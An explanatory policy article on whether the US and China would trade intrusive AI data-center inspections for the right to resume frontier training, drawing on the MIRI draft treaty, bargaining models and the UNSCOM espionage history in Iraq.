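# Would states accept intrusive data-center inspections in exchange for resuming frontier AI training?

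## What would a data-center inspection involve, and how could it be tied to resuming training?

In a data-center inspection, outsiders check the computers that build and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, either during a visit or through a standing arrangement. They might check how many chips a site holds, what the chips are doing, and whether an agreement permits it. Researchers have proposed such inspections mostly to police an international limit on the largest training runs. If the leading AI powers had halted those runs, each could also be required to admit inspectors as a condition of resuming them. As of December 2026, no such halt exists and no state has a right to inspect another's AI data centers, so this bargain is hypothetical. Whether governments and companies would accept it depends a good deal on what the inspectors would want to see.

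Software trains a model by feeding it enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the billions or trillions of numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs improve. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Frontier training, which produces the most capable models, takes tens of thousands of specialized chips or more, running for weeks or months. Engineers wire the chips into a cluster so that they can work on one job. That job, which may be training a model or answering users, is the cluster's workload. The data center's logs are its records of which jobs ran, when and on which chips. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of that year at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP.

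### Why a ban is hard to check from outside

Big AI data centers are hard to hide. One Nvidia H100, a chip that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity, draws about as much power as an average American home. A site with hundreds of thousands of them draws as much as a small city, and its transmission lines are visible in satellite images. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a long international halt.

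Locating a data center does not show whether it is training AI or serving users. Most chips that run AI can also train it, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research, so overhead images cannot confirm an owner's promise that a cluster only serves users. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a site's total computation from its electricity use. This gives a rough upper limit on what the site could have trained, but does not distinguish training from serving users.

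Anyone cheating would also avoid the obvious sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect covert training to be spread over many smaller networked clusters, of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small sites too. Self-reporting by the owners is no replacement for external oversight, according to the United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

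### A ladder of access

The remaining option is to send inspectors inside. An inspection is intrusive when outsiders enter a site and see equipment, records or work that its owner would rather keep private, and inspections can be intrusive to many different degrees.

In the simplest inspection, inspectors walk the halls, check the racks and serial numbers against the owner's declaration, and look for signs of tampering. This tells them whether the site holds what the owner declared, and the maximum speed at which the owner could cheat. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at a good working pace need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At the same pace per chip, 100,000 H100s need less than three hours.

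A chip count starts to go out of date when the inspectors leave. Fixed cameras and tamper-evident seals let inspectors monitor doors, racks and cable connections, and tell whether anyone has moved, added or rewired chips since the last visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already uses both on a large scale. Scher and colleagues cite its more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals.

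Meters on the power and network cables can give some indication of whether chips are training a model, which cameras cannot show. Training creates very heavy network traffic because the chips must constantly send each other corrections to the weights, while answering a user in text creates little. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would hold up against a state that tries to disguise the pattern. They are more hopeful if the owner briefly opens its code so that inspectors can learn what each kind of job looks like on the meter. They are keener still on limiting the traffic itself. For example, 128 chips could exchange data freely among themselves, while the cable leaving the group would be throttled so that it could carry text to users but not the traffic of a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the wiring to check this limit, but not any code.

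Inspectors would next check the job logs to see whether the owner can account for its chips' time. Over 30 days, a cluster of 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours to account for. If inspectors confirm the logs for 7.1 million of them, the remaining 100,000 are enough for about 3.6 × 10²³ operations at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, or roughly a third of a 10²⁴ run. One month with a gap that size is reassuring, but three in a row are not, because together they would be enough for a full run. Confirming the logs is the weak point. Inspectors would rerun some of the logged jobs to see whether the results match, which requires a computing facility that both sides trust not to leak what it processes. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult to achieve, and much current research is on checks that would reveal less.

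Interviews can reveal undeclared sites, which instruments at declared sites cannot do. Technicians, suppliers and researchers know where chips went and what their colleagues are working on. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so the number of people to interview is manageable. They would let the home state sit in on the interviews, which would protect the staff from misconduct but presumably also make them less frank.

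At a higher level, inspectors read the training code, the data and the records of the run. They need this access to tell whether a permitted run matches its owner's description and uses permitted methods. The same access exposes algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished training methods that may fit on a few pages and that a visitor can memorize.

The top level is permanent presence. Resident inspectors see all of this as it happens, and they can refuse a training run before it starts instead of discovering it afterwards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant in the country, although they work for the same government that licenses the plant.

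How intrusive inspections would have to be depends on the state of the technology. Scher and Thiergart found in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed still needed years of development, and that physical access could often substitute for the missing tools. MIRI thinks counting chips and installing cameras could begin almost at once. Much of the less intrusive equipment is still in trials. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* (2026), a post by a hardware firm with an interest in the field's success, describes a pilot system for re-running jobs that covers one rack of chips. A deal made soon would therefore rely on the intrusive forms of access, which governments and companies have the most reason to refuse.

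### The MIRI draft agreement

The fullest treaty text so far is the one Scher and colleagues published for MIRI in November 2025. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all mental tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. They expect that to take a long time, possibly decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its initial Executive Council, and a technical body would do the daily work. The limits on training are these:

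| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban's threshold is low, at a tenth of the computation used to train the strongest systems of 2024. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed it by mid-2025. They set it low partly to allow for better methods, which produce more capable models from the same computation every year.

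The proposed rule for chips is stricter than the one for training. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to physical inspection. States would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters, would update the register every 90 days, and would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Verification at these sites would be continuous, using resident inspectors, cameras, meters, declared workloads and re-run jobs. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

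Undeclared sites would be subject to challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits made because another state suspects a violation. The inspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, to a team that both it and the accusing state accept. This system has a major weakness because a challenge inspection needs consensus in the Executive Council. Only the United States and China would sit on the council at first, so each could block an inspection of itself, although a veto would look bad.

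The agreement would run indefinitely, and none of its articles sets a test for resuming larger training. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that leaders might adopt: a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Legally, resumption would probably mean that the technical body raises the thresholds, and either member of the Executive Council could veto that.

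Under this draft, a state that accepted every inspection could keep using its chips but would not gain the right to train frontier models. If inspectors cannot get enough assurance about a cluster, its owner must switch it off. The draft comes closest to exchanging access for resumption in its clause on chip factories, under which production must stop wherever monitoring is missing and may continue once the technical body declares the monitoring acceptable.

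Inspectors can confirm that a training run matches what its owner declared, but a declared run can still produce an unsafe model. If governments had halted training because they feared losing control of AI, they would want evidence about the models as well as inspections. If each had stopped mainly because it feared the other's secret progress, inspections would resolve most of that concern. Exchanging inspections for resumed training therefore makes the most sense when the halt came from fear of a rival, or late in a halt that came from fear of losing control.

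### The bargain in steps

A deal that trades access for resumption therefore has to go beyond the MIRI text, though it can borrow most of that text's procedures. First, every party stops training runs above an agreed size and either uses its clusters to run existing models for users or leaves them idle. Next, each party declares its sites, the number and type of its chips, their serial numbers and how they connect. Rivals compare this list with chip sales records, satellite pictures and their own intelligence.

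A baseline inspection checks the declaration against what is at the site. Inspectors count the chips, install seals, cameras and meters, and record ordinary workloads so that later readings can be compared with them. Disputes about missing chips are best resolved at this stage, because nobody is training and delay gives neither side a lead.

Then one party gets permission for something limited, perhaps a single run of a stated size at a named site. Inspectors would check that the training follows code and data agreed beforehand and that chips outside the run only serve users, both of which are example claims in Amodo's post. Inspectors keep their access during the run and after it, because the next run may start the following week on the same machines. Under the MIRI draft, if monitoring turns up worrying abilities or behavior, the technical body can order a pause until it judges that the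 run can safely continue.

Before training resumes, inspection is a condition for restarting. A state that refuses it stays halted, and if the parties disagree about what the inspectors found, training remains paused, which is the safe outcome. After the restart, inspection becomes a condition for continuing. A state that refuses inspectors at this stage already has chips running and a partly trained model whose weights it can copy. Disagreement now favors that state, because its training continues unless the others act to stop it.

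A government seeking permission to resume training would prefer one thorough inspection at the start and few afterwards. It would not accept the same terms for a rival, since a clean inspection in March proves little about October. Any workable agreement probably has to make each further run conditional on access during the last one, so that a state always risks losing its next run if it blocks inspectors.

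### Whether any government has proposed it

As of early December 2026, no government is publicly known to have offered or demanded a deal that trades data-center inspections for resumed training. Washington and Beijing agreed in September on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) and in November on "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026), but neither report mentions inspectors. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western scholars, sets out ways for the two countries to check each other's commitments. It concludes that arrangements acceptable to both still need research, testing and talks with the authorities and industry.

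Outside scrutiny of AI companies is advancing faster within the United States, but those doing it are domestic. The companies' voluntary accord with the White House includes independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, and three bills in Congress that would let a federal regulator block dangerous models.

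*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), from Sanders and Casar, is the proposal closest to a halt with a conditional restart. It would ban superintelligence outright and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Sanders and Casar also want the United States to pursue international agreements against superintelligence, but their summary of the bill gives foreign inspectors no role.

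## Why would a government accept inspection rather than stay halted or break the halt?

Suppose a government has halted its frontier training, and its rivals will let it resume only if it admits inspectors. It can accept, refuse and stay halted, or restart without permission (a breakout). It will accept only if inspection is better for it than either alternative.

The main drawback of accepting inspection is that inspectors would learn more than whether the state is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit weapons, even though arms races are expensive and two rivals could usually reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreement. Many scholars instead blame fear of secret cheating, but a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect.

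### Enough for one side, safe for the other

In one model, a state may arm while a rival watches it. The first state can stay closed, leaving the rival with only its own spies and satellites, or open up to inspectors. Opening up makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also help the rival in a later war or arms race.

An inspection deal must make detection likely enough that cheating is not worthwhile. The required chance of detection is higher if the state could arm quickly or gain a lot by arming. The deal must also limit access enough that the rival gains more by keeping it than by exploiting what it has learned. As an invented example, suppose cheating stops being worthwhile once the rival has a 60 percent chance of catching it, but any access that gives more than a 40 percent chance exposes too much. No inspection system can then meet both conditions. If a sensor that reveals less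 raises the safe limit to 70 percent, any chance of detection between 60 and 70 percent meets both.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspectors learned only about compliance, however tempting it was to cheat. Enough access would expose cheating at once, and the rival could respond just as it would have without a deal. Refusing inspectors is also poor evidence of guilt, because in the model a state without a deal stays closed to protect its position in a conflict, even when everyone already knows that it is arming.

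The model predicts the most trouble where the restricted activity looks like a permitted one and takes place in the same building as other secret work. Data centers fit that description, since one cluster may train models, serve customers and run military workloads.

### What the historical cases show

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow the regime, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. The presidential palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programs also ran Saddam's personal security. Almost all the obstructed visits were to sites like these, and in captured recordings senior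 officials discuss the danger that inspectors' requests posed to the regime.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track. The same powers failed to limit aircraft and armies, partly because a factory for civilian planes could switch to bombers. Those limits would have required inspectors, and Britain opposed inspection. A state may want to hide weakness as well as strength. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low some stocks of war material had fallen, which would give France reason to doubt Britain's promise of protection.

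During the Cold War, a 1964 attempt to freeze strategic weapons failed, but similar talks later succeeded because satellites had made the limits easier to check from outside. Mobile intermediate-range missiles were harder to monitor that way, so the United States first demanded inspections anytime and anywhere, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. The eventual treaty allowed narrower inspections and provided for a sensor that showed whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

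The interwar case is probably the best evidence. In the same years, the same governments limited the arms they could monitor from outside but failed to limit the rest. In Iraq, fear of spying drove the obstruction, but it is less clear that it prevented a deal, since Washington might have rejected any arrangement that kept Saddam in power. The missile treaty is also hard to interpret, because the Soviet Union got a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, between the two rounds of talks. Coe and Vaynman report that the political leadership came to see the military's objections as mostly a cover for waste and incompetence, so the leaders' opinion of the danger of inspection may have changed more than the danger itself.

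The arms races in these cases account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in important places, though it did not necessarily cause that share of the spending. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* offers a rival explanation, that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before verification matters. Vaynman's later work gives politics a larger role. According to the New Books Network's summary, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. The trade-off therefore better explains which deals two willing governments can make than whether they are willing.

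### What the right to resume adds

In ordinary arms control, a state that turns inspectors away can go on arming. Under a halt, it stays halted. Refusal then has a cost even if nobody punishes it, and acceptance brings a right that the state could not otherwise use legally. A government should accept if:

value of resuming + assurance about the rival − cost of disclosure > the larger of 0 and the value of breakout

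Staying halted counts as 0, and the other values are gains or losses compared with that.

One benefit of inspection is assurance, because each side worries that the other is still training. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that when an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks of AI became intolerable, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the Treasury said more firmly that America can't pause because the Chinese won't. If officials mean this, they should place a high value on access to Chinese data centers. But they may be citing China to avoid a policy they already dislike.

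These invented numbers illustrate the choice. The state ahead in frontier AI (the leader) and the state behind (the follower) each value resuming at 10, full assurance at 3 and breakout at 6. The follower loses 6 from disclosure and the leader loses 14, because the leader has more unpublished methods to protect. Managed access, which lets a state shield unrelated secrets, halves these losses but lowers the value of assurance to 2.

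| Option | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Resume with full access | 10 + 3 − 6 = 7 | 10 + 3 − 14 = −1 |
| Resume with managed access | 10 + 2 − 3 = 9 | 10 + 2 − 7 = 5 |
| Stay halted | 0 | 0 |
| Break out | 6 | 6 |

The follower accepts inspection under either full or managed access. The leader would rather stay halted than give full access. It prefers resuming under managed access to staying halted, but resuming is worth 5 to it and breaking the halt is worth 6. The leader therefore accepts managed access only if the value of breaking the halt falls below 5, or if better shielding brings its disclosure cost below 6.

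The value of breakout depends largely on how the others would respond. Suppose the leader has an even chance of gaining 12 if nobody responds in time or nothing if somebody does, which gives the 6 in the table. If the chance of a timely response rises from 50 to 60 percent, breakout is worth only 4.8 and the leader accepts managed access. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues rely on such responses because detecting secret violations cannot prevent open ones. The responses would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the offender's AI development.

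A government therefore has reason to accept inspection in exchange for training only while the halt holds. If either state could restart without consequences, breakout would be worth the full 10. Even the follower, which gets 9 from managed access, would then refuse inspectors because it could train without permission.

The leader and follower may still be able to bargain. At the original values, the follower gets 3 more from managed access than from breakout, while the leader gets 1 less. A concession that moves between 1 and 3 units to the leader would satisfy both. It might be a larger training allowance, although this could leave the follower permanently behind.

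The calculation also changes if a government halted because it feared losing control of AI, a fear that data-center inspections would do little to ease. It might value resuming at 2 instead of 10. Managed access would then be worth −3 to the leader, which would stay halted as long as breaking the halt looked as dangerous as before.

### Breakout gets easier with time

A halt may become less secure for both sides the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Training stops, but computing capacity keeps doubling every six months, so a secret program that starts later has more chips and reaches the leader's level sooner. If the follower started one at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it started after two years, it would need 5.74 months. The leader would have that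 long to discover the program and restart its own.

As this time shrinks, monitoring has to find cheating faster, which costs more, until the cost exceeds what the countries gain from cooperating. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. These figures depend on payoffs Gan chose for illustration and are not predictions of how long a real treaty would last.

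Monitoring can make cheating unprofitable without being nearly certain to detect it. At the start of Gan's pause, a 32 percent chance of catching the follower in time is enough. But a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, so a government that fears a single successful breakout would want much more monitoring than the model requires.

Gan's conclusion is in tension with Coe and Vaynman's result that states can reach a deal even when breakout is tempting. Coe and Vaynman treat monitoring as free apart from the secrets it reveals, while Gan includes a cost for monitoring but leaves out the secrets. Monitoring under a real agreement would both cost something and reveal secrets, so if Gan's other numbers were right, cooperation would probably end before 18.9 months.

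This makes it risky to wait for better inspection tools. Less intrusive equipment would reduce the harm from disclosure, but breakout could become more attractive in the meantime. The leader in the example would accept managed access if breakout were worth 4 in the first year of a halt, but would refuse the same terms if that value rose to 6 by the third year. Limits on new chips would slow this change, because compute growth is one of the inputs that most affect Gan's dates.

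### Better monitoring and a confident leader

Technology might not reduce the drawbacks of disclosure at all. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, takes three warnings from arms control and argues that in AI, each of the problems they describe makes the others worse. The paper considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs and let each other monitor them, without limiting capability.

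Coe and Vaynman warn that evidence of compliance comes mixed with secrets. Tools that get better at spotting a forbidden run also get better at working out secrets from harmless-looking records. A state also has to consider future tools, since its rival can store the records and analyze them years later. Finally, politicians decide how much checking is enough. In 1963, Moscow offered three inspections a year for a nuclear test ban, and Washington wanted seven. Opponents of a deal can treat any remaining doubt as a reason to demand more inspections.

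Daley describes how these problems can make each other worse. A state that fears spying restricts the data it hands over, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic critics use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying, so a better monitor can make agreement harder.

This could happen, but it need not. The missile sensor of the 1980s gave inspectors the answer they needed and revealed less than a search would have. A state has less reason to accept a new tool if it adds more to disclosure than to assurance, and more reason if it reduces disclosure. Daley's remedy is "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can verify what a monitoring channel collected, kept and passed on. Daley admits that nobody has shown this to work against a hostile state. It would also do little about stored data, whose future value to a rival is hard to estimate.

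Daley adds that a leader has no incentive to join if it expects its lead to become lasting and decisive, because monitoring would warn its rivals. Similarly, in Gan's model, cooperation lasts 18.9 months if the leader expects a 50 percent share of control from an open race, but only 2.9 months if it expects 60 percent.

But a halted leader, unlike Daley's, cannot keep training if it refuses, so its confidence matters only if it thinks it could break the halt and win. Leaders also sometimes join agreements to stay ahead. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as the three main purposes of arms control negotiations, and finds that the Nixon administration combined them in the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in 2026 that the United States is most likely to succeed in engaging China on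 AI safety if it keeps its lead in computing power. A leader might well sign an agreement that preserved its lead, but the follower would have good reason to refuse it.

### Trade pressure on the follower

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to reject any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. In an earlier Lawfare essay, they write that second place is frightening because it could mean annihilation in a war against an opponent with overwhelming, AI-powered military dominance. Some American proposals would give China grounds for that fear. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official cited in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, wants agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development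 and "modest" ones on American capabilities.

In the example, the prospect of permanent second place might reduce what resuming is worth to the follower from 10 to 4. Managed-access inspection would then be worth 3, which is better than staying halted but worse than a breakout worth 6. A trade threat that lowered the value of breakout by more than 3 would make inspection the better choice.

The threat would have to be believable. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that Washington held back from imposing new export controls or sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage in 2025 because it feared upsetting a trade truce. Beijing might doubt that a government so cautious about spying would restrict trade over a refused inspection. Carrying out the threat would also be costly. *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul, 2026) says that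 the American economy would lose over $1 trillion in sales in a decade if it tried to decouple from China, although restricting only some trade should cost less.

China is vulnerable to pressure in some ways. In *U.S.-China Economic and Trade Relations (Year in Review)* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a Chinese economy under serious strain but finds that the Communist Party's priority industries still receive plenty of support and capital. If AI has the same protection, trade pressure would hurt Chinese households well before it slowed Chinese data centers.

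American pressure also does nothing about American reluctance. In the original example the leader refuses and the follower is willing, so throttling the follower's trade would target the wrong government. Neither government currently wants to slow down. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, note that President Donald Trump has shown no interest and that Beijing dismissed American companies' calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Singer attributes Beijing's reaction partly to its opposition to American containment, and a trade threat would probably look like containment. Singer also thinks China's position may change as its companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. That would make breakout less attractive without any threat from Washington.

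Forced access can work for a while. Under the Treaty of Versailles, Allied inspectors supervised Germany's disarmament so closely that even France admitted the system worked. As the Allies withdrew that supervision in the 1920s, Britain worried that it would no longer be able to tell whether Germany was complying.

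## What secrets could inspectors carry away?

An AI data center holds several kinds of secret that leak in different ways, but the examples so far use a single number for the harm from disclosure. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, name models, data and code as the main things that verification must protect. A government would also worry about exposing its military workloads, the design of its chips and networks, and the building itself.

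The table starts with the secrets that the least intrusive access would expose.

| Secret | Access that first exposes it | How it could leave the site |
|---|---|---|
| Site layout and weak points | Walking the halls | In an inspector's memory |
| Chip and network design | Checking racks and wiring | In memory, photographs or cable measurements |
| Military and intelligence workloads | Meters, then logs | In readings of when chips are busy, then in job records |
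| Customer data | Logs and re-run jobs | In copied records |
| Weights | Re-run jobs, or devices that read traffic between chips | As a very large file |
| Algorithmic secrets | Interviews, then reading code | In memory or a few pages of notes |

Model weights are probably the most valuable single secret inspectors could take. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A rival that stole the weights could erase years of technological advantage, remove the model's safeguards and pass the model on to others, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns.

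Model weights are also hard to carry out by accident. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Nobody can memorize that, but it fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second link would move it in about four and a half hours. Searching inspectors at the door therefore addresses much of the risk. Equipment they leave behind is a bigger worry. Baker and colleagues describe devices that intercept the data passing between chips. During training, that data includes corrections to the weights, so someone who secretly controls such a device might be able to rebuild parts of the model.

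Inspectors can memorize algorithmic secrets while checking the code, so searching their bags doesn't protect those secrets. The loss of a secret is permanent, but it matters less as rivals discover the same methods themselves.

Customer data belongs to people who never agreed to an inspection. Logs may show who rented the chips and when, and re-running a job that served users could expose what they typed. The company might then lose customers or face lawsuits. If a defense ministry shares a cluster, the timing of its work alone can be sensitive, because a sudden rise in use might warn a rival of an operation.

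Buyers of commercial chips already know a lot about them, so the more sensitive hardware secrets are domestic chip designs and ways of wiring thousands of chips together. Counting a state's chips can also expose weakness, as the Admiralty feared a count of its stocks would.

Inspectors would learn a site's layout on their first visit, because anyone counting racks will also see the transformers, cooling plant and cable entry points. Knowledge of these weak points may stay useful for as long as the building stands, whereas training methods go out of date in a few years. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that data centers may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm rivals.

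Some supporters of inspection give states a reason to worry about what inspectors learn. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) suggests that if the United States or China refused access or later withdrew it, the other could use sabotage to slow that country's AI development. One example is an attack on chips modeled on Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges. A state that admitted inspectors and later expelled them would face the threat of sabotage from a rival that had already seen inside its data centers.

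### Three different fears

People often call all of this espionage, but it covers separate fears, and a measure that eases one may do nothing for another.

A company mainly fears that the inspectors, or the government behind them, will pass its methods or weights to a competitor. It would then lose money and market position. Inspectors with no ties to the industry would reduce the risk, and a government could in principle compensate the company for any losses.

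A defense ministry fears that a foreign military will learn its secrets. Like a company, it wants to protect model weights and methods. It also wants to protect site layouts and classified workloads, which are of little use to a commercial rival. A leak to another government does harm even if that government shares nothing with companies, and compensation wouldn't repair the harm.

Even if inspectors learned nothing, a government would still fear losing sovereign control, because it would give up the power to decide who enters its territory and when. In 1991, Iraq rejected the United Nations' proposed rules of access as an infringement of its sovereignty. It signed them that May under heavy pressure from the Security Council, including an implied threat of renewed military action.

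Sending Swiss rather than American inspectors to a Chinese data center would ease the commercial and military fears if Beijing trusted the Swiss not to share what they saw. It would do little about sovereignty, because foreigners would still have a right to enter. Letting China reject particular inspectors would help with sovereignty, but an approved inspector could still memorize a training method.

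### The UN Special Commission in Iraq

The main precedent for these fears is the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in April 1991, after the Gulf War. UNSCOM had to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. The International Atomic Energy Agency handled nuclear work. UNSCOM's inspectors could enter any site without notice, take documents, interview staff and install monitoring equipment, and Iraq had no right to refuse.

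UNSCOM relied on weapons and intelligence experts whom governments lent to it and continued to pay, according to the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Replaces UNSCOM; Paves Way for Inspections, Sanctions Relief*. Weiner (1999) reports in *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* that more than 7,000 inspectors served over seven years.

The eavesdropping began as a way to find hidden weapons. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) traces its history using accounts from American and UN officials. The forces that hid the weapons used the same encrypted radio frequencies as the forces protecting Saddam Hussein, so anyone listening to one group also heard the other. In 1995 Scott Ritter, an American inspector, proposed that inspectors carry commercial radio scanners supplied by Israel. UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, approved the plan in 1996.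 Inspectors recorded Iraqi radio traffic and took it to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. This was too slow to help during a visit, but inspectors learned from it how Iraq concealed things. In early 1997 Ekeus told members of the Security Council that tracking weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam.

In March 1998 the United States took over the operation, for reasons the participants dispute. American officials said carrying the scanners had become too dangerous. Automatic receivers now sent the traffic by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. Israel had returned complete transcripts, but the NSA returned only parts, and only UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy could see them. The United States kept the rest, including material that might help destabilize the regime.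 UNSCOM could not know whether it was getting everything relevant to its work. Its officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to see the raw material at NSA headquarters.

An inspection body that depends on a member's best intelligence will have trouble treating its members equally. Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, told Weiner that letting in the French, the Chinese and the Russians "would kill it".

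Iraq banned inspections in August 1998 and the remaining monitoring on October 31. In December, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, just after UNSCOM's inspectors left. Arkin (1999), in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*, found that 49 of the 100 targets were palaces, security services and other parts of the regime, and only 13 were facilities associated with banned weapons or missiles. He also reported that the military based its targeting folders on the folders UNSCOM had prepared for inspecting particular buildings. This is the clearest example of a site's layout passing from inspectors to a military that then attacked it.

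American newspapers broke the story on January 6, 1999. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) described an operation to penetrate Iraqi intelligence and follow Saddam's movements. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that Clinton administration officials acknowledged the same day that they had received intelligence, but called it a byproduct of inspections. They denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam. By January 8 they had confirmed the radio monitoring and said that the material Washington kept had been little help in its campaign against the regime.

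A Washington Post report on March 2 was worse for UNSCOM. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* recounts the Post's claim that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. The antennas picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders. Unlike the radio monitoring, this operation had nothing to do with banned weapons, and UNSCOM did not know about it. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, citing the Post, identifies the technicians as intelligence operatives. The White House would not say whether it had hidden the operation from UNSCOM.

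A data-center agreement would have the same weak point, because somebody has to install and repair the cameras, meters and network devices. Even honest inspectors could bring in another state's listening equipment.

### What the spying did to the commission

Iraq's refusal came months before the newspaper reports, but the reports made it much harder to restore inspections on the old terms. Butler, already under fire in the Security Council, announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term (Arms Control Today, *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*). Russia called for UNSCOM's elimination. Butler, Ekeus and Secretary-General Kofi Annan worried that the charges could hamper verification of future arms control agreements.

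That December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with another commission, UNMOVIC, with Russia, France and China abstaining. Under *UN Resolution 1284*, its staff would be international civil servants. Its chairman, Hans Blix, said in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* that the commission would receive intelligence but give its suppliers nothing in return. He also promised to dismiss any inspector who worked for another agency. The Mail & Guardian reported that only a quarter of the 270-member team came from UNSCOM and that 27 members were American.

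The Institute for Science and International Security argued that refusing to share findings with governments would weaken inspections, because inspectors who found suspicious equipment had routinely asked the country that supplied it for more information.

In July 2002, while Iraq was still keeping the new inspectors out, Ekeus said publicly that the United States had sought information on where Saddam was hiding. He added that the information could interest anyone who wanted to target Saddam personally (The Irish Times, *America 'exploited' UN Iraq arms inspectors*). Within weeks, Iraq's foreign minister sent the interview to the Security Council (letter in Scoop, *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq*, 2002). Iran has since made similar accusations against the International Atomic Energy Agency.

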